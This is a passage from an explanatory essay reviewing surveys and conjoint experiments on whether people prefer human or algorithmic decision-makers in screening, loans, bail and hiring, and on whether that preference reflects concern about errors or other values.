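The number of innocent passengers flagged varied at random from 1 to 30. Respondents chose between identifying criminals, even if that meant more false alarms, and protecting innocent passengers' privacy, even if that meant fewer warnings about real threats. Someone who saw 10 false alarms and chose identifying criminals would presumably tolerate more than 10, while someone who chose privacy would want fewer. From these choices, the researchers estimated that people would tolerate about 26 false alarms among 200 air passengers (13%) and 22 among 200 ferry passengers (11%).

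Whether the police had found four real threats or none made no measurable difference, which suggests that people were not weighing the innocent passengers against the criminals caught. They may instead have been stating a general attitude to security. Nobody saw more than 30 false alarms, so the estimates are close to the limit of what the survey tested.

The Finns' 13% is about twice what the Germans would accept, but the Finns were asked about much less serious mistakes. An innocent passenger who was wrongly flagged lost some privacy, not a loan or a job, because a human always caught the error in time. People may put up with many machine errors if they trust someone to correct them. But the survey cannot confirm this, because Finns have unusually high trust in their police and everyone read about the same infallible police check, while real checks might be less careful. Wernick and colleagues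 calculate that screening with so many false alarms would require about 140,000 manual checks a day across the EU.

### Different reasons for the same answer

Three people might tell a pollster, for different reasons, that AI may read their scans only if a human reviews its work. One thinks that AI misses too many tumours. Another expects it to miss very few, but worries that it will miss a large one that any radiologist would notice. The third trusts the AI completely, but wants a doctor to look at the scan and talk about what it means. Asking for reasons helps, but the résumé comments from 2018 show that people who ask for a "human component" may still be talking about mistakes.

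Most of these polls also leave out the possible drawbacks of involving a human. Pew and Quinnipiac did not mention a longer wait, a higher bill or the mistakes a reviewer might add. Almost anyone will accept a second opinion with no drawbacks, so the polls show how many people want a human but not how strongly they want one. When Bigman and Gray's participants had to accept 20 more failures in every 100 decisions to keep a doctor in charge, most chose the machine.

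We also don't know what kind of human reviewer the respondents have in mind. A patient may picture an attentive specialist with plenty of time but get a tired one who has 200 scans to approve that morning.

In the German survey, people who expected more errors also accepted more, so the error rates that people say they accept are not fixed limits either. Someone who allows 6 mistakes in 100 might allow 10 after learning that the best available system makes 15. A pollster could learn more by asking each person how many mistakes they expect from the program alone and from the program with a reviewer. The pollster could then ask whether they would still want the reviewer if the two numbers were equal. Those who said yes would probably have a reason other than the number of errors, unless they did not believe the numbers could be equal.

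## Experiments that separate the reasons, 2021–2026

Since 2021, several teams have tested whether people who ask for a human want fewer mistakes or something else. They told participants how often each decision-maker errs and varied the error rate independently of whether a human or an algorithm decided, or used a similar design.

### How a conjoint experiment works

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, used a conjoint experiment, the method with which Schaap and Bosse studied investments and dating. They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems each and asked which system they would rather be evaluated by. This was one of the pairs:

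| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | AI alone | A human, after a suggestion from AI |
| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | 10% | 30% |
| Explanation of the decision | None | Meaningful |
| Human evaluation from the start, on request | Available | Available |
| Human review after a rejection | Available | Available |
| Independent bias audit | Not available | Not available |

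One choice isn't enough to tell whether someone values having a human involved. Someone who picks B may want the human or the explanation, and someone who picks A may like humans but care more about errors. A computer fills in each row at random, so across more than 15,000 pairs, the systems with a human have about the same mix of error rates, explanations and other features as the systems without one. If people choose the systems with a human more often, the human must be the reason.

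Experiments that ask people to choose between systems can separate these reasons only if accuracy and human involvement vary independently. If every system with a human also made fewer mistakes, the choices could not show whether people wanted accuracy or a human. The experiments also need to state each system's accuracy, because people would otherwise guess it. Without that information, a job seeker who assumed that recruiters make fewer mistakes would make the same choices as one who wanted to be treated with respect.

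Varying both also allows a second test. Suppose a reviewer rescues half of the qualified applicants whom a system wrongly rejects. If the system rejects 10% of qualified applicants, the reviewer rescues 5 in every 100, and if it rejects 30%, the reviewer rescues 15. A job seeker who cares only about being rescued should value the reviewer about three times as much in the second case, while one who wants a person's attention has no such reason to value the reviewer more.

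The results are averages that combine how many people prefer something with how strongly they prefer it. A minority who strongly prefer having a human involved can outweigh a majority who slightly prefer the software.

### Accuracy, price and a car loan

For *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch collected 3,971 usable responses from American online workers. Each worker imagined one of four situations, which were applying for a $20,000 car loan, seeking a place in a promising drug trial, contesting a traffic ticket, and competing for a coffee shop's gift card. The survey randomly assigned each worker a human or algorithmic decision-maker, described both, and let the worker switch.

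Bambauer and Risch described accuracy in words. The table shows how many people chose the algorithm.

| | Algorithm "fairly inaccurate" | Nothing known about the algorithm's accuracy | Algorithm "fairly accurate" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human "fairly inaccurate" | 52% | 69% | 79% |
| Nothing known about the human's accuracy | 33% | 50% | 63% |
| Human "fairly accurate" | 26% | 42% | 55% |

The error-rate explanation predicts this pattern. As the algorithm went from the less accurate option to the more accurate one, its share tripled.

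Overall, 52.2% of people chose the algorithm, which Bambauer and Risch treat as a challenge to the common view that people want humans to decide. But only the algorithm was offered as cheaper or faster, never the human. When price and speed were equal, 38% chose the algorithm. The share rose to 47% when the algorithm was faster, 57% when it was cheaper and 66% when it was both. These four conditions were about equally common, so the overall figure is close to their average. If the human had been cheaper or faster as often, most people would probably have chosen the human.

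The same problem affects the Brookings summary's claim that people split about evenly when the human and the algorithm were equally accurate. Most people chose the human when neither was described as more accurate: 65% when they knew nothing about accuracy, 64% when both were fairly inaccurate, and 60% when both were fairly accurate. If people had preferred the human only because they assumed it made fewer mistakes, learning that both were fairly accurate should have brought the figure close to 50%. But "fairly accurate" is vague, and some people may have imagined a higher standard for the human.

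Many people would give up their preferred decision-maker for a modest saving. When the algorithm was inaccurate and the human accurate, 17% chose the algorithm if both cost the same, and 34% chose it if it was cheaper. In the loan scenario, cheaper meant an interest rate of 3% instead of 5%. The money was imaginary, however, and people may be more careful with a real loan application.

Bambauer and Risch conclude that people want a human more as the stakes rise. The share who chose the human was 44% for the gift card, 50% for the drug trial and 56% for the traffic ticket, but only 42% for the loan, which matters far more than a $250 fine. They suggest that the loan decision may have seemed less subjective. Another possibility is that people hoped for leniency in traffic court. The driver in the story did not quite stop at a stop sign, so an accurate judge would probably impose the fine, but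 a sympathetic one might waive it.

### When people guess the accuracy

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, asked people what they believed about accuracy instead of telling them. The 1,598 Americans they recruited online read about police searching people for weapons, a school choosing its students, and officials deciding where to settle refugees. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four arrangements and kept it the same across all three stories. The table shows average ratings from 1 to 7.

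| Who decides | Fairness | Believed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An official alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| An official who always analyses the case as well as consulting an algorithm | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| An official who usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| An algorithm that nobody can overrule | 4.64 | 4.83 |

People thought decisions were fairest and most accurate when an official always analysed the case alongside the algorithm. Most of this arrangement's advantage in perceived fairness over an official alone disappeared once the researchers accounted for perceived accuracy. The error-rate explanation predicts this, since two independent assessments may well catch more mistakes than one.

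Believed accuracy did not explain why the algorithm alone came last. People thought it was about as accurate as an official alone, and controlling for believed accuracy barely changed the gap in fairness between the two. So people seemed to like close human involvement partly because they expected fewer mistakes, but to dislike having no human involved for some other reason. That reason need not be values. The survey asked only about overall accuracy, and someone could rate the two as equally accurate while expecting the algorithm's mistakes to be stranger or harder to correct.

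The comparison also relies on beliefs that the researchers measured but did not vary. Someone who already considers an arrangement fair may rate it as more accurate for that reason. If so, controlling for perceived accuracy also removes part of fairness's effect.

The differences in fairness ratings were small and depended on the official. In the policing story, a police officer deciding alone scored 4.51 and the algorithm alone 4.50. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that people had lost trust in the police after events such as the murder of George Floyd. A general respect that humans owe each other would not explain why the human advantage disappeared in the policing story.

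The third arrangement, in which the official kept the final say but usually just followed the algorithm, is the hardest to reconcile with European law. Regulators might call the official's role a token gesture. People still rated this arrangement about as fair as one in which an official did all the work, perhaps because they assumed the official would step in when it mattered.

### Judges and algorithms with the same record

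*Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024) reports a much larger conjoint experiment, which gave 9,030 American adults exact error rates in mid-2022. About half considered whether to hold criminal defendants in jail before trial, and the rest considered bank loans. Each person compared ten pairs of decision-makers. Some people saw only humans, some saw only algorithms, and some saw one of each in every pair.

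Bansak and Paulson randomly varied three error measures. In the loan version, these were the share of loans not repaid, the share of reliable white applicants refused, and the share of reliable minority applicants refused. They also calculated the gap between the two refusal rates as a measure of unfairness. The table shows how many percentage points a decision-maker's chance of being chosen fell for each one-percentage-point increase in a measure.

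| One percentage point more of | Jail before trial | Loans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crimes by people mistakenly released, or unpaid loans | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| Low-risk white people jailed or refused | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Low-risk minority people jailed or refused | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Gap between the two groups | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The columns are not directly comparable because error rates ranged from 10% to 50% in the jail version and from 0% to 10% in the loan version. Within each column, people gave the most weight to harm to society. Labelling this measure a crime rate or default rate, rather than an error rate, may have made it more prominent.

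The gap between the groups mattered least to people. In the jail version, they valued closing a gap of 20 percentage points only as much as cutting the wrongful jailing of both groups by about three points. But when Bansak and Paulson asked people directly for their top priority, more named equal treatment of the groups than a low rate of wrongful jailing or refusal. People may endorse fairness in principle more than they act on it. They may also have overlooked the gap because they had to subtract one figure from another to see it, although educated people and those who took longer over the survey gave it no more weight.

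These weights were nearly the same for humans and algorithms. In pairs that included one human and one algorithm, the differences were not statistically significant. This result counts against one version of the error-type explanation, in which people judge an algorithm more harshly than a person for jailing the innocent or treating racial groups unequally. It is not evidence either way about strange mistakes or mistakes that nobody notices.

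Humans and algorithms had the same error rates on average, yet people chose the human more often. The split was roughly 54% to 46% in the jail version, a gap of 7.6 percentage points, and 52% to 48% in the loan version, a gap of 4.3 points. In the jail version, an algorithm could be chosen as often as the human if about 8 percentage points fewer of the defendants it released went on to commit crimes. No reduction in the gap between racial groups would have been enough by itself.

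Much of this remaining preference is associated with beliefs about accuracy, although it looks like evidence for the values explanation. After the comparisons, Bansak and Paulson asked participants who performs better in the real world.

| Who people thought was both fairer and better at preventing crime or default | Chose the human, jail before trial | Chose the human, loans |
| --- | --- | --- |
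| Humans | 63% | 59% |
| Algorithms | 44% | 46% |

People who trusted algorithms more in real life also chose them more often in the experiment. They may not have believed the error rates on the screen, or they may have relied on their existing opinions when two options looked similar. Their choices may also have influenced their stated opinions, since people who had just chosen the human ten times may have said that humans perform better in order to be consistent. In either case, giving people exact figures did not stop them from judging accuracy in their own way.

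The loan version could have included a lender that made no errors, since each of its three error measures could be zero. But all three would be zero in only one profile out of 1,331, or about 21 of the profiles that people saw when comparing a bank manager with an algorithm. That is too few to show whether people still prefer a human when neither the human nor the algorithm makes mistakes.

Bansak and Paulson asked people whom they would prefer to make decisions about defendants or applicants in general. People awaiting a decision about themselves may answer differently. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked participants whether they would want each procedure for themselves and for the public. They found little sign of such a difference, but their participants were only imagining being affected.

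### Reviewers who might change their minds

More than twenty workers wrote to Bambauer and Risch after the researchers' survey software rejected their answers for failing an attention check, begging for a human to overrule it. They had already lost their 50-cent payment, so a review could only help them, whether or not the software was right.

People who have been refused something may want a favourable decision rather than a correct one. In 2022, Henrietta Lyons and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment in which people imagined that an algorithm had refused them a loan and chose how they wanted the decision reviewed. They preferred a human reviewer, but they cared more about how the review worked and how long it took. When people explained what made a review fair, they mentioned the chance of a favourable outcome as well as being understood and treated with dignity.

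In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) proposed that people want control over a review to improve their chances, and prefer human reviewers because humans seem easier to influence. In their online study, participants with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Participants also thought it important to interact with the reviewer, both to influence the outcome and to make sure the reviewer understood them.

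The link with personality is only a correlation, and people who like control may want a human for other reasons. Influence can also mean either correcting a mistake, as when a borrower shows the reviewer that a missed payment belongs to somebody else, or seeking leniency, as when a borrower hopes that being friendly will get an employee to overlook payments they did miss.

The second borrower does not fit any of the three explanations. This person isn't worried about errors or asking for respect, and would be worst off with a perfectly accurate machine. As software improves, people who expect a correct refusal have more reason to want a human they can persuade. Demand for a human could therefore stay high even if everyone believed the software was accurate. This might also explain why people wanted a human most for the traffic ticket, and why the weaker workers in the slider experiment seemed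 to pay for one.

People sometimes prefer the algorithm when they have nobody to persuade. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, for example, most participants chose a model over an equally accurate human. They were predicting other people's test results, so they had nothing to gain from a human's sympathy.

In a 2023 experiment on loans, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues found that adding a human supervisor did not make people think a decision was fairer, but explanations and a way to contest the decision did. In 2025 her group followed interviews with an experiment on algorithms that help enforce public policy. The decision-maker's identity affected how fair people thought the decision was, through their judgements of the decision-maker's ability and integrity. Ability fits the error-rate explanation, while integrity is closer to values, although an honest official may also make fewer mistakes.

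### What job seekers would trade

Wang and colleagues posted their plans before they examined their results. Their participants were job seekers, three-quarters of whom said that AI had evaluated them before. The error rate, the share of qualified applicants whom a system wrongly rejected, was 10%, 20% or 30%.

The table shows how much each feature raised a system's chance of being chosen, averaged over everything else. The last column shows how much that effect changed when the error rate rose from 10% to 30%. All figures are in percentage points.

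| Feature | Effect on choice | Change as errors rose from 10% to 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A human involved in the decision | 27.2 | −4.6 |
| Human review after a rejection (appeal) | 15.6 | +0.1 |
| Human evaluation from the start, on request | 12.9 | +0.5 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 | +1.0 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 | +1.2 |

Cutting wrongful rejections of qualified applicants from 30% to 10% raised the chance that job seekers would choose a system by 28.5 percentage points. Putting a human into the decision had about the same effect, so job seekers could easily prefer a less accurate system with a human to a more accurate one without.

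The last column tests whether people want an appeal only to correct mistakes. Each additional percentage point of wrongful rejections made people about 1.4 points less likely to choose a system. If people valued an appeal only for correcting mistakes, they must have expected it to rescue about 55% of the applicants wrongly rejected. An appeal should then have been worth about 8 points when the system wrongly rejected 10% and about 23 when it wrongly rejected 30%, but its value barely changed.

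A statistically insignificant result does not prove that nothing changed, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real change, so Wang and colleagues used an equivalence test. Before looking at the data, they decided that a change of less than 5 points in either direction would be too small to matter. They checked whether the whole range of plausible values, a 90% confidence interval, fell within that limit. For appeals, the interval ran from −2.0 to +2.2, which would have passed even a 3-point limit. The option of a human from the start and the bias audit also passed, as did explanations in a separate analysis.

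Human involvement did not pass, because its interval ran from −6.7 to −2.5. A human was worth 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. If people wanted a human to catch mistakes, the value should have risen with the error rate. Wang and colleagues do not conclude that it fell, since the drop appears only at the highest error rate and is not significant in a statistical model that uses odds instead of percentage points. A drop could also be consistent with wanting a human to catch mistakes, because people have little reason to trust a human in charge of a system that wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants.

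### Could people still be thinking about mistakes?

Another result suggests that catching mistakes is not the main reason people want a human involved. The experiment included two kinds of human involvement. In one, the AI made a suggestion and a human decided. In the other, the AI screened applicants first and a human decided among those who passed, so the human could not catch qualified applicants the AI had wrongly rejected. The second arrangement was still worth 25.7 points more than AI alone, compared with 28.7 for the first. The difference between the two arrangements did not grow with the error rate either.

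Some participants may have missed the distinction, since the screen described each arrangement in a few words. But if most of them understood it, participants valued a human who could not correct the mistake the experiment measured about nine-tenths as much as one who could.

The size of the effects supports the same conclusion. When a system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, people valued having a human involved as much as a 20-percentage-point reduction in wrongful rejections, twice the reduction possible. They valued an appeal slightly more than eliminating all wrongful rejections. This comparison is rough because it assumes that the last few mistakes matter no more than the others. People may value perfection far more than a small improvement, as Dietvorst and Bharti found in forecasting. Wang and colleagues also warn against treating such comparisons as the exact rate at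 which people would trade one feature for another.

It is also unclear whether participants thought the error rate included the human's corrections. If they took 10% as the rate after the human had decided, they must have had some reason other than accuracy to prefer the human at a fixed error rate. If they took it as the AI's rate before the human stepped in, they may have expected the human to lower it.

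Wang and colleagues suggest other possible reasons why people value an appeal the same amount even when the system makes more mistakes. People may trust the appeal less as mistakes increase, or they may take its existence as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate. Either could cancel out a growing wish for corrections.

A simpler possibility is that participants just added up each option's good points. They were paid an average of £0.84, at a rate of about £10 an hour, which implies that they spent roughly five minutes on the whole survey. Someone comparing two columns that quickly may count an appeal and a low error rate as separate advantages, without considering that the value of an appeal depends on the error rate. They would then value an appeal equally at every error rate, even if they wanted it only to correct mistakes. Researchers could test this by telling people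 how many wrong rejections the appeal would correct at each error rate and checking whether they still valued it equally.

An appeal was worth about 2.5 points more when a human had already made the decision, though this result also depended on the statistical model. If people did think about how the features interact, it should have been worth less, because there would be fewer mistakes left to catch. Job seekers may expect an appeal to get a better hearing at a company that already uses people to decide.

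### Why the human was worth so much more in hiring

The 27-point effect of involving a human in the hiring experiment is several times larger than the 4 to 8 points Bansak and Paulson found. One reason may be that Bansak and Paulson compared a human working alone with an algorithm working alone, while every human in the hiring experiment also had help from AI. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants rated that kind of combination highest, partly because they thought it was the most accurate.

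The participants also had different interests. The job seekers were choosing who would judge them, so they had more reason to want a person they might persuade, and a recruiter's mistake in their favor would not hurt them, at least at first. Bansak and Paulson's participants were choosing for everybody, so they also had to consider crime and unpaid loans. The hiring experiment did not include the share of unqualified applicants who got through, so it could not show whether people would accept a higher share to keep a human.

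Participants in the hiring experiment did not have to pay or wait longer to have a human involved. They had to choose one of the two systems even if they disliked both. Wang and colleagues recruited them online, so they may not represent job seekers in general, and people might act differently when they need work than they do in a survey. On five-point scales, participants' average intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring was 3.24, but their average rating of such employers' right to decide this way was 2.85.

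### How often a system errs, and how

In the hiring experiment, job seekers learned that a system rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants, but not whether it rejected borderline applicants or obviously strong ones, whether other employers' systems would reject the same people, or whether anyone would notice. Lenders A and B, which wrongly refused the same number of people but in very different patterns, would have looked identical in the table that participants saw. The bias audit was the only feature that concerned who suffered the errors, and the table did not give its result.

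The error-type explanation could hold even if people's desire for a human doesn't rise in proportion to the number of mistakes. Someone who fears one absurd rejection that no recruiter would make could want a human just as much at a 10% error rate as at 30%. An added row in the table could test this by showing whether most recruiters would also have turned down the rejected applicants.

The experiment also never tested a system with zero errors. A human was worth 28.5 points at the lowest error rate, but at that rate one in ten qualified applicants was still rejected, and each participant could imagine being one of them. To test the case of Lender C, researchers would have to include a system that never rejects a qualified applicant and then ask participants whether they believed that it never did.
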